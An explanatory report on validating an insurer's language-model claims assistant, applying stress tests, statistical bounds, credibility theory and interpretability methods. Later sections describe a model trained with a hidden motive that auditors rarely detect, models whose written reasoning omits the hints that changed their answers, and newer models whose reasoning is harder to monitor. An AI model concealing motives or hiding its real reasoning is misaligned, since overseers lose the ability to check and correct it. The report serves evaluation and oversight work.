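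Adversaries cause a different problem because they don't choose their messages at random. The forecast by Jones and colleagues leaves out people who adapt their queries to the model. A message that ordinary customers would almost never write has practically no weight in that forecast. But if somebody posts it on a forum and it works half the time, 40 readers could get 20 false promises that day. Because an adversary needs only one possible route, red-teaming is more useful than forecasting for deliberate misuse.

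### A reverse stress test for the assistant

Suppose the board decides that 500 false promises in a month would be unacceptable. Honouring them at £3,000 each would cost £1.5 million, and staff could not reach everyone before some had hired builders. If the assistant averages ten independent false promises a month, the chance of 500 is negligible. Many replies would have to be wrong for the same reason, so the validator looks for causes they could share.

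The validator finds three possible causes. The first is out-of-date wording. The insurer revises its policy once a year, and this year it removes some cover that comes up in 2,000 conversations a month, or about 67 a day. If the search tool kept fetching the old wording, the assistant would promise the removed cover every time and pass 500 false promises on the eighth day. Based on the insurer's records, one update in 20 seems to go wrong like this, and the validator judges that half of such faults would last eight days. The chance of passing 500 false promises this way is therefore 1/20 × 1/2, or one in 40 a year.

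The second is the storm. If the lookup tool failed in a fifth of the 400,000 conversations, 80,000 customers would be affected. If one in 50 of them asked about fences or sheds without having bought the option, there would be 560 false promises at the stress test's rate of 35 per cent. The validator estimates a one in ten chance of such a storm each year and a one in ten chance that the tool then fails on this scale, so the combined chance is one in 100 a year. The third is a message that spreads on a forum.

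| Route | False promises in a month | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool keeps the old wording for eight days | 533 | 1 in 40 |
| Storm, with the lookup tool failing | 560 | 1 in 100 |
| Message that spreads on a forum | Possibly thousands | No defensible figure |

The probabilities are rough, but the first would still exceed the second if it were halved. A red team that tested only the model would not find this route, and the word-for-word check on quotations would also miss it if it used the same outdated file. It takes little effort to have somebody ask the assistant, on the day of each revision, a few questions whose answers have just changed. Catching the fault on the first day would limit the damage to about 67 false promises, which is still above the monthly limit of ten but far below 500.

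The storm would then be the most likely of the routes that have an estimated probability. The insurer can close that route with ordinary software that passes a conversation to staff whenever the lookup fails, so the model never has to answer without the result. The insurer cannot rank the forum message against the other routes, because its probability depends on what somebody decides to try. It can still limit the harm, for example with an alarm that goes off when many customers send nearly identical messages on the same day.

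## Repeating runs and deciding how many are enough

The tester put the same 480 questions to the assistant twice under the same conditions, and four answers differed. A validator has to know how large this background variation is before reading much into any test result. Under Article 242(5) of the Solvency II rules, an insurer with an internal model must analyse how stable the model's output is across different calculations that use the same input data. Actuaries do this with a stability test.

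### Why simulation models need a stability test

The chain ladder doesn't need repeat runs, because the same table of payments gives £4.65 million every time. Internal models usually simulate thousands of years with random storms and reserve shortfalls, and the actuary reads the required capital off the results. Under Solvency II, the required capital is the loss that the insurer should exceed in only one year in 200.

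The large insurer's storm claims and reserves had standard deviations of £8 million and £6 million, which combine to £10 million. Its one-in-200 loss is therefore £25.8 million above its expected loss. If the actuary simulates 10,000 years, only about 50 of them are worse than that, and how bad those 50 are is partly luck, so a second run with new random numbers will give a different estimate. The standard deviation of the estimate between runs is about £0.5 million, and the actuary can cut it to £50,000 by simulating a million years.

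The actuary could also fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that every run gives the same answer. This makes the result reproducible but no more accurate, because the chosen seed may happen to give an unusually favourable answer.

A language model's replies vary between runs because the software samples each token, much as an actuarial simulation's results vary because it samples random events. But an actuary averages over all the simulated years and reports one figure, whereas each policyholder who questions the assistant gets a single reply. Testers can use more runs to estimate how much the replies vary, but this doesn't reduce the variation that customers see.

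### Why replies still vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the reply should be the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by giving an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

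The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this kind of difference can decide which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the same server. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, which varies in size with demand, and the software chooses the order in which it adds numbers to suit the size of the batch. Many engineers instead blamed the chips for adding numbers in whatever order their parallel calculations happened to finish. The lab disputes this because repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times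 on the same chip gave identical results.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the chips also changes replies. It reports the largest effect in models that reason at length, because one early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. Scores from the model that judges the assistant can vary too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists language model judges among the tools whose users wrongly assume that the same prompt will always produce the same output.

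*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed removes the variation from sampling, while removing the variation from rounding requires software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies with such software. In a separate speed test, the software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26, though the researchers had made little effort to speed it up. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that suppliers of serving software have begun to adopt the method.

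An insurer that could buy this from its supplier would find failures easier to reproduce and investigate. The assistant would be no more accurate, though. A question it answered wrongly would get the same wrong answer every time, and a customer who worded the question slightly differently might still get a different answer.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the insurer asks 3,000 different questions, chosen at random from what customers ask, and finds no false promises. If the true rate were p, the chance of 3,000 clean replies in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

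(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. A rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 false promises in a million conversations, a hundred times the insurer's limit, so a perfect score on 3,000 questions is still consistent with a very bad assistant. The same calculation gives the size of test that each of the insurer's limits requires:

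| Limit | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| False promises, 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| False denials, 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Answers to excluded questions, 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Needless handovers, 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |

Because the judge misses 5 per cent of false promises, the test in the first row would need about 315,000 replies rather than 300,000. The judge would also raise some 6,300 false alarms for handlers to check. Even a good assistant would probably fail this test. If its true rate were one in 200,000, half the limit, it would make 1.5 false promises on average in 300,000 replies and have only a 22 per cent chance of making none. To give good assistants a fair chance, the insurer would have to run a larger test and allow a few failures.

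The tester must also choose the number of trials in advance. A team that keeps testing until it has 3,000 clean replies in a row will eventually get them from almost any assistant, so the 0.1 per cent bound would be invalid.

### Why ten runs of one question are not ten trials

Finding 5,000 different questions is a lot of work, so a tester may be tempted to ask 500 questions ten times each. Suppose that 200 of the 5,000 replies are wrong, or 4 per cent. If repeated replies tend to be right or wrong together, the tester has much less information than 5,000 separate questions would give. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if replies to one question are no more alike than replies to different questions, and 1 if each question is either always right or always wrong. For m runs of each question and a correlation of ρ:

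effective number of trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If runs of the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the 5,000 runs provide as much information as 5,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 780, independent trials. Doubling the runs to twenty per question would raise this only to about 806, and no number of runs could raise it above 833, so the tester would learn far more from new questions.

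The right width for the error bars depends on what the insurer wants to claim. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test questions, from generalised accuracy, which covers all the similar questions the tester might have picked. The 95 per cent interval for the error rate is 3.7 to 4.3 per cent for these 500 questions and 2.6 to 5.4 per cent for policyholders' questions in general. Treating the 5,000 replies as independent would give 3.5 to 4.5 per cent, which is wrong for both purposes. The insurer needs the widest interval because its customers will ask questions that were not in the test.

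Repeating questions reveals what kind of fault the assistant has. A 4 per cent error rate could mean that it always gets 20 of the 500 questions wrong, or that it gets every question wrong once in 25 tries. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, describes tests in which models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set about reading simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the set about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

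If the same 20 questions go wrong in every run, someone should read them and look for a cause, such as a badly worded clause or a search tool that fetches the wrong page. If the errors are scattered across questions and runs, the insurer can have the assistant answer each question twice and pass the conversation to staff when the answers disagree.

Different questions can be correlated too, for instance if several depend on the same exclusion. Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues, tests models on easy questions in families of four and allows for this correlation with a family-clustered bootstrap. The method draws 136 whole families at random from the 136 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the range of the middle 95 per cent of scores is the error bar. For the top 12 models, the correlation within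 families was only 0.09 to 0.20. By the formula above, the 544 questions therefore gave as much information as roughly 340 to 430 independent ones.

### Right once and right every time

If an assistant answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers all eight of a policyholder's questions correctly is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. To get 95 per cent of such eight-question conversations entirely right, it would have to answer 99.4 per cent of questions correctly.

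When the same question comes up eight times, perhaps from eight neighbours after a storm, the chance of eight right answers depends on how errors are spread across questions. If 5 per cent of questions always go wrong and the rest never do, the chance is 95 per cent. If every question has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong each time it is asked, the chance is 66 per cent. Real models lie between these extremes, so a tester has to measure consistency directly.

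Kelly and colleagues do this by running each question six times and working out how often four of the six runs, picked at random, would all be right. If c runs were right, the estimate is the number of ways to pick four right runs divided by the number of ways to pick any four:

chance that all four are right = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, the question scores 83 per cent for a single try. The consistency score is the share of possible sets of four runs in which all four answers are right. Only 5 of the 15 sets qualify, so the question scores 33 per cent. It scores 100 per cent if one right answer in four is enough, which is how developers often report results on hard problems. The researchers score a family by multiplying the consistency scores of its four versions.

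| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | All four versions right four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varies between runs. When it gets one of these questions wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again, so asking twice and comparing the answers would catch almost none of its errors. Asking twice would catch many of GPT-6 Luna's errors. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when the answer has to be right on every run. Refusals account for 4.4 points of the larger gap, because Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of runs.

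More reasoning made some models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent on the strictest measure between low and maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Neon barely changed. Adding a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, since different companies' models often fail on the same wording. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three versions produced 11 failures combined.

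The insurer sets its limits in numbers of conversations, so the single-try rate is the right comparison. The stricter measures are more useful for choosing between two suppliers with similar rates, because neighbours who get opposite answers to the same question will reasonably complain.

### The full-credibility standard

Actuaries have dealt with scarce data for over a century. According to the textbook chapter *Limited fluctuation credibility theory*, the first paper on how far an insurer should trust an employer's own claims record when setting that employer's premium for workers' injuries was written in 1914 by an actuary called Mowbray. A since-revised Actuarial Standards Board standard defined credibility as the predictive value an actuary attaches to a body of data. Full credibility means relying on that data alone.

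Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets out the usual derivation. The actuary wants the number of claims, N, to have a probability of at least p of falling within a fraction k of its expected value, μ. Claims that occur independently roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is √μ. Dividing the permitted error, kμ, by √μ gives k√μ standard deviations. For a probability of 90 per cent, the normal distribution requires 1.645 standard deviations, and with a permitted error of 5 per cent:

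0.05 × √μ = 1.645, so μ = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

An actuary therefore gives full credibility to data with about 1,082 expected claims. Data with fewer claims get a weight equal to the square root of the ratio of their number to 1,082. The 90 and 5 per cent are judgements, and an actuary who chose 95 and 7.5 per cent would need only 683 claims.

The standard counts claims rather than policies, so the equivalent for the assistant is to count errors rather than conversations. At a 4 per cent error rate, collecting 1,082 errors would take about 27,000 independent replies. If false promises occurred at their limit, collecting 1,082 of them would take 108 million conversations, or nine years of use. A month with ten false promises would get a weight of under 10 per cent.

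### The Bühlmann weight and hierarchical models

The square-root rule depends only on how much data the actuary has, and ignores how good the alternative is. In 1967 Hans Bühlmann took account of both. The estimate is a blend, Z × (own result) + (1 − Z) × (wider average). Let σ² be the variance of one observation around the group's true rate, and τ² the variance of the true rates between groups. With n observations, the blend's expected squared error is:

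Z² × σ² ÷ n + (1 − Z)² × τ²

The first term is the risk of trusting a small sample, and the second is the risk of trusting an average that may not apply. The total is smallest when:

Z = n ÷ (n + k), where k = σ² ÷ τ²

This k is different from the 5 per cent margin above. Suppose the assistant gets 4 per cent of all questions wrong, and the true error rates for different topics have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then σ² is about 0.036, τ² is 0.0025 and k is about 14. If the test contains only five questions on heat pumps and the assistant gets two wrong, the raw error rate is 40 per cent. The raw rate gets a weight of 5 ÷ 19, or 26 per cent, so the blended estimate is about 13 per cent. That is more believable than 40 per cent, but still high enough to justify writing more questions about heat pumps.

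Nobody appears to have published an application of credibility theory itself to testing language models. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) does the reverse, building credibility weights into a neural network for actuarial prediction. But some evaluators already use a closely related method, the Bayesian calculation that Bühlmann's formula approximates in a simple way. That calculation was often too hard to do in full, but computers can now do it.

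*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The software fits hierarchical models, in which replies are grouped by question, questions by topic and topics by wider domain. Estimates at each level use information from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for tests with fewer than 20 results, where conventional methods become unreliable. This is useful when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

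A hierarchical model also produces a range of plausible error rates with a probability for each, so the insurer can estimate how likely the true rate is to exceed a limit. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this is better than using a threshold alone, which would put scores of 24.9 and 25.1 per cent in different categories. However, somebody has to choose a prior, the model's starting assumption, and that choice can affect the answer when there is little data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses mainly non-Bayesian methods, but concludes that reporting no uncertainty at all is a far greater risk than choosing the wrong school of statistics.

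Evidence for the hierarchical approach is encouraging, though some of it comes from people promoting the same software. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four methods. On a test of agents, the estimated effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data with a hierarchical model than with a clustered bootstrap. Pooling can also show where adding questions wouldn't help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model. Some of the variation comes from how well a model suits a particular scaffold, so an insurer that tests its assistant with only one search tool can't find out how it would do with another by adding questions.

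### Borrowing from earlier versions

When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the insurer has few results for it but many for its predecessors. Suppose earlier versions got 4 per cent of questions wrong on average, and their true error rates had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then σ² is about 0.038, τ² is 0.0001 and k is about 380. If the new version gets 12 of 200 questions wrong, or 6 per cent, its own result has a weight of 34 per cent and the blended estimate is 4.7 per cent.

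Here n has to be the effective number of trials. If the insurer ran 500 questions ten times each, the 5,000 runs would count as 780 effective trials, and the right weight would be about 67 per cent. Using 5,000 for n would give 93 per cent.

The earlier results also reduce the amount of testing needed. *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) gives a rule of thumb for converting one theory's standard into the other's. The rule multiplies k by the expected claim frequency to express it as a number of claims, then multiplies by eight to get the standard for full credibility. For the assistant, this gives 380 × 0.04 × 8, or about 120 errors, which would take around 3,000 replies instead of 27,000.

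All this assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, which is reasonable for next year's home insurance claims but risky for a retrained model. Suppose the new version gets 20 of the 200 questions wrong. The blend would turn 10 per cent into 6.1 per cent, and could hide a serious fault behind the good record of models the insurer no longer uses. Before blending, the insurer should check whether the result is plausible for a version like the others. It would expect about eight errors from such a version, give or take three or four, so 20 is a strong sign that the new version is different and that its result should stand alone. The insurer should also drop the old results if it has changed the policy wording, the system prompt or the search tool.

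Blending is most dangerous for the rarest errors. Suppose earlier versions averaged ten false promises per million conversations, with a standard deviation of five per million between versions. Then k is about 400,000, and a test of 3,000 questions on the new version would have a weight of less than 1 per cent. The insurer would be approving the new version almost entirely on the record of earlier ones. A million conversations over the first month of use would raise the weight to 71 per cent, provided the insurer found every false promise. But customers would already have received those promises.

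## Understanding a model whose workings cannot be read

None of the tests described so far requires any knowledge of how the assistant produces its replies. Actuaries are expected to know something about how a model they rely on works. They also judge its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and method are justified, regardless of its results.

In the chain ladder example, when the claims department began paying faster in 2025, the model's output looked no more unusual than in other years. But an actuary who knows that the factor of 1.5 depends on the speed of payment would ask about staffing, and could correct the reserve months before the error showed up in the payments.

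### The duty to understand

Under the Actuarial Standards Board's ASOP No. 56, actuaries who communicate a model's results should understand its basic operations, important dependencies and major sensitivities. They should also understand known weaknesses in its assumptions and methods, and practical limits such as poor data or a lack of time. Britain's TAS 100 has a shorter, stricter rule that practitioners "must ensure they understand" the models they use, including their intended uses and limitations.

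How much practitioners need to understand about a model depends on their role. According to the FRC's guidance, a developer may need to know the source code, and a validator may need to know the detailed specification and how well the controls work. The guidance also suggests that practitioners may need a greater understanding of a model that is complex or strongly influences decisions. This is awkward for language models, because their complexity also makes them hard to understand.

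The FRC accepts two ways of gaining this understanding. In the direct approach, the practitioner reviews the code and the resulting parameters. In the indirect approach, if the model is too complex for that, the practitioner can use other tools to analyse how it arrives at its results. A practitioner who has tried such tools and still cannot understand an AI model "may be unable to comply" with the standard, and may wish to reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose.

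### Passing over the most accurate model

The FRC's Example 7 shows how a practitioner might weigh understanding against accuracy. A motor insurer sets its prices with a generalised linear model, which in its usual form multiplies a base cost by a factor for each characteristic of the customer. If the base is £400 and the factors are 2 for drivers under 25 and 1.5 for living in a city, a young city driver has an expected claims cost of £1,200. Anyone who knows motor insurance can question either factor.

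The practitioner builds four more complex models on the same data and ranks all five for accuracy on hold-out data. Each model also gets two ratings for how well people can understand it, one before and one after the practitioner applies explanatory tools.

| Place for accuracy | Model | Understandable by itself | Explainable with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (most accurate) | Complex model 1 | Low | Medium |
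| Second | Complex model 4 | Medium | Medium |
| Third | Complex model 2 | Low | High |
| Fourth | Complex model 3 | Medium | High |
| Fifth | Generalised linear model | High | High |

To rate explainability, the practitioner asks whether the output, the relative importance of the inputs and the interactions between inputs all seem reasonable. The forum that approves pricing models needs to be as comfortable with the new model as with the old one, so the practitioner rejects models 1 and 4, the two most accurate. Model 2 is more accurate than model 3, but it depends more heavily on explanatory tools, which have limitations. The practitioner therefore recommends model 3, judging that its accuracy justifies the extra risk compared with the existing model.

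The example only ranks the models by accuracy, so a reader cannot tell how much accuracy the insurer gave up by choosing model 3. The choice was easy if model 1 predicted claims only slightly better, but if the gap was large, customers would be paying less accurate prices so that a committee could follow the calculation.

The home insurer could make the same comparison. Its equivalent of the generalised linear model is a menu where customers pick the type of damage and see an answer that claims handlers wrote in advance. Staff can trace every answer to a rule, but the menu doesn't help a customer whose problem is not on it. A third option, between the menu and the assistant, is a system in which a language model reads the customer's message and picks one of 300 prewritten answers. It could pick the wrong one, but it could not invent a clause. The insurer should test all three before deciding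 that it needs free-form replies.

### Partial dependence, Shapley values and LIME

Suppose one of the complex pricing models predicts these claims costs, and a quarter of customers belong to each group:

| | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or over | £400 | £600 |
| Under 25 | £800 | £1,400 |

A partial dependence plot shows the average effect of one input. The software sets every customer's age to under 25 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 25 or over. The averages are £1,100 and £500, so being under 25 adds £600 to the average prediction. The effect is £400 in the countryside and £800 in the city, but the plot does not show this difference. Individual conditional expectation plots would, because they draw a separate line for each customer. The average effect also depends on the mix of customers. If 80 per cent of them lived in cities, it would be £720.

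Shapley values divide one customer's prediction among the inputs. The calculation for a young city driver starts from the average prediction of £800 and adds her characteristics one at a time. Adding her age first raises the prediction by £300, while adding it after her address raises it by £400. The average over both orders is £350, and the same method gives £250 for her address. These add up to £600, the difference between the average prediction and hers. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to calculate, so software approximates the values. The FRC also notes that the method assumes inputs are independent, an assumption that would be wrong if hardly any young drivers lived in the countryside.

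LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. Suppose it explains the young city driver's prediction using only older city drivers and young countryside drivers. The simple model would subtract £800 for being older and £600 for living in the countryside. It would match the complex model for those two groups, but it would predict a cost of zero for an older driver in the countryside, when the complex model predicts £400.

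Youth adds £600, £350 or £800, depending on the tool. All three figures are correct, because each tool measures something different, but a committee that saw only one could easily misread it. The practitioner in Example 7 therefore treats the tools themselves as models, and tells the forum about any limitations that are material to its decision.

These tools were designed for tables of inputs, but a tester can adapt parts of them to text. If a question contains a number, the tester can vary it and draw something like a partial dependence plot. For the policy's 60-day limit on empty houses, the tester could put 30, 59, 60 and 90 days into each of 200 questions and plot how often the assistant replies "covered". The line should drop from 100% to 0% at 60 days. A gradual slope would mean the assistant is not applying the limit as a strict cutoff.

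Shapley values are harder to adapt. A policy with 40 clauses has over a trillion possible combinations of clauses, many of which would make no sense as a policy. Removing one clause at a time, as in the sensitivity tests, is a substitute that requires only 40 versions of the policy. The tester could tell from the 36 missed changes that the assistant had failed to use the wording, but not what it had used instead.

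### Turning a model's activations into text

Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into sentences. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow a close reconstruction.

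Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the method to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an auditor to discover it. Even with the method, the auditor succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools alone.

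Much of what the explanations say is also invented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from the tools that Anthropic had released for four open models. Another language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text the original model had been reading. For all four models, more than three quarters of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text. In one example, from a version the researchers trained themselves, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly said that the text mentioned a real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

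The same explanations were still useful. A judge who saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Lek and colleagues think the training causes both results, because it rewards any wording that helps reconstruct the activation, true or not. When they repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, though more slowly with their own training method. Their check covers only claims about the source text, so it does not show how often an explanation is wrong about the model's internal calculation, which is harder to verify.

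Anthropic advises looking for themes in the explanations instead of trusting single claims, and confirming findings by other methods. That would help an insurer check whether the assistant's internal processing involved leaks at all. But cover usually depends on details, such as whether the leak was gradual and which exception applies, and that is where the explanations are least reliable.

A full account of how the network works looks further off. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for one, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate activations already support monitoring at Anthropic, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team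 away from reverse-engineering whole networks.

Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron, which would make individual neurons nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata argues that they misread the early evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the argument a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, a validator would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce the answer that a policy covers a carpet.

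### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and anyone can read it without special tools. This reasoning is useful to a validator only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, then with a hint towards one answer, and select the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier researchers had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per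 cent for DeepSeek-R1.

These figures are less precise than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which text the researcher reads, since a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. The insurer should therefore keep the reasoning whenever the supplier provides it, because most of the acknowledgements do not appear in the final answers.

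How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When it was a user's opinion, they acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time. Suppose the insurer adds "my neighbour has the same policy and says this is covered" to 500 questions, and this changes 40 answers. At Young's rate, the reasoning would mention the neighbour in about 22 of them. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would miss the other 18, which a tester would find by comparing the answers with and without the sentence.

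Written reasoning can be more trustworthy when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also that it can be "performative", where the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. If that holds for insurance, a model's reasoning about an exception to an exclusion is more likely to have affected its reply than its reasoning about an ordinary leak, which may be mostly performative.

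This source of evidence may also be shrinking. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An insurer that based its approval on readable reasoning could lose that basis when it moves to a more capable model.

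### Whether good results can replace understanding

Some people would conclude that nobody can validate a language model for serious use. The FRC's warning about compliance gives some support to this conclusion, at least for technical actuarial work. Tests cover only the past and the cases somebody thought of, so on this view a validator who cannot explain the results has no reason to expect them to continue.

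Taken literally, that would rule out people as well. The insurer cannot inspect a claims handler's brain, but it lets handlers answer questions after training, testing and supervision. The comparison is limited, though, because managers know from long experience how handlers go wrong, and a handler who understands an exclusion will not forget it just because the customer has a different name. Language models fail in less familiar ways, as when a small one had trouble with the fraction 2/7.

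The opposite view is that outcomes, comparisons and controls are enough. The Federal Reserve's guidance partly supports this. Under the guidance, validators normally assess a model's design, assumptions, choice of data and developmental testing, but the guidance allows that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than examining the theory. It excludes generative AI, so it does not endorse this approach for the assistant. Comparing the assistant with another language model would also provide weak evidence, because different companies' models often fail on the same question. Comparing it with experienced handlers would be more informative.

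RGA, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has tried validating a generative tool by its outcomes. *Reimagining Model Validation* (Chan, Wu and Seabaugh, 2026) describes how RGA validated DigitalOwl, a vendor's product that summarises medical records for underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant and at what price. The validators could not see how the model worked. They reviewed the vendor's documents and test results, then ran their own tests on underwriting cases with verified reference data.

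They scored the output in two ways. A different language model rated each case as a whole for factual accuracy, completeness, medical precision and agreement in meaning with the reference. Software also measured vector similarity by comparing the embedding of each section (a numerical representation of its meaning) with that of the matching reference section. The model's ratings were mostly high, while the similarity scores were lower and more spread out. When a section scored "good" or "excellent" for similarity, the model nearly always put the whole case in the same band. RGA also plans to monitor the tool in use and have people investigate whenever an indicator crosses a threshold.

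Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than Chan and colleagues suggest when they treat it as more meaningful than any single score. Both methods use the same reference data, so neither would reveal an error in it. Vector similarity can also miss small changes that reverse the meaning. A summary that reads "no history of heart disease" may score well against a record that reads "history of heart disease". The article gives no error rates, so a reader cannot tell how often the tool got an important fact wrong. Good scores also cannot establish that a model is explainable or interpretable, although the article lists both among the qualities its approach helps to establish.

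RGA has an interest in the result because it implements the product, and its article includes an advertisement for it. The validation team was, however, independent of the underwriters who use the tool, and KPMG gave an outside view of the framework. The case shows that an insurer can organise this kind of validation, but it offers little evidence of how well the tool performed.

Relying on outcomes is still easier to defend for RGA's tool than for the home insurer's assistant, because an underwriter can check a doubtful summary against the medical records and makes the final decision. A policyholder with a leaking washing machine cannot check the assistant's reply and may act on it within minutes.

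### Trusting results outside the tested cases

Conceptual soundness gives a validator a reason to trust a model on untested cases. Because the annuity's value always falls as the death rate rises, two boundary tests were enough to limit every other answer. Nobody has a comparable theory for the assistant, so its correct answers about 59 and 61 days do not guarantee a correct answer about 75.

Suppose the insurer adds an exclusion for fires caused by e-bike batteries. With the menu, a handler writes one new rule, and anyone can confirm that the other answers have not changed. The insurer has only indirect evidence that the assistant will apply the new clause correctly. It could gather this evidence by leaving questions about certain clauses out when it tunes the system prompt, then testing the assistant on those clauses.

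Each clause in that test counts as one trial, however many questions the tester asks about it. If the assistant handled all 40 clauses correctly without having been tuned on them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate for a new clause would be 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7 per cent. That bound assumes that new clauses resemble the tested ones, and the insurer would have to understand the model to know which resemblances matter.

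The insurer can understand the system around the model much better. It can give good reasons for making the assistant answer from the customer's own wording, quote a clause and hand over when a lookup fails. Ordinary software enforces some of these rules, and a reviewer can read its code. Set against the items in ASOP No. 56, the assistant compares with the reserving model like this:

| What an actuary should understand | Reserving model | Assistant |
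|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | Every multiplication | The software around the model, but only the general principle of the model itself |
| Important dependencies | The speed at which the insurer pays claims | The search and lookup tools, plus unknown habits from training |
| Major sensitivities | Calculated for any change | Measured for the changes somebody tested |
| Known weaknesses | Mostly predictable from the method | Mostly discovered through failures |

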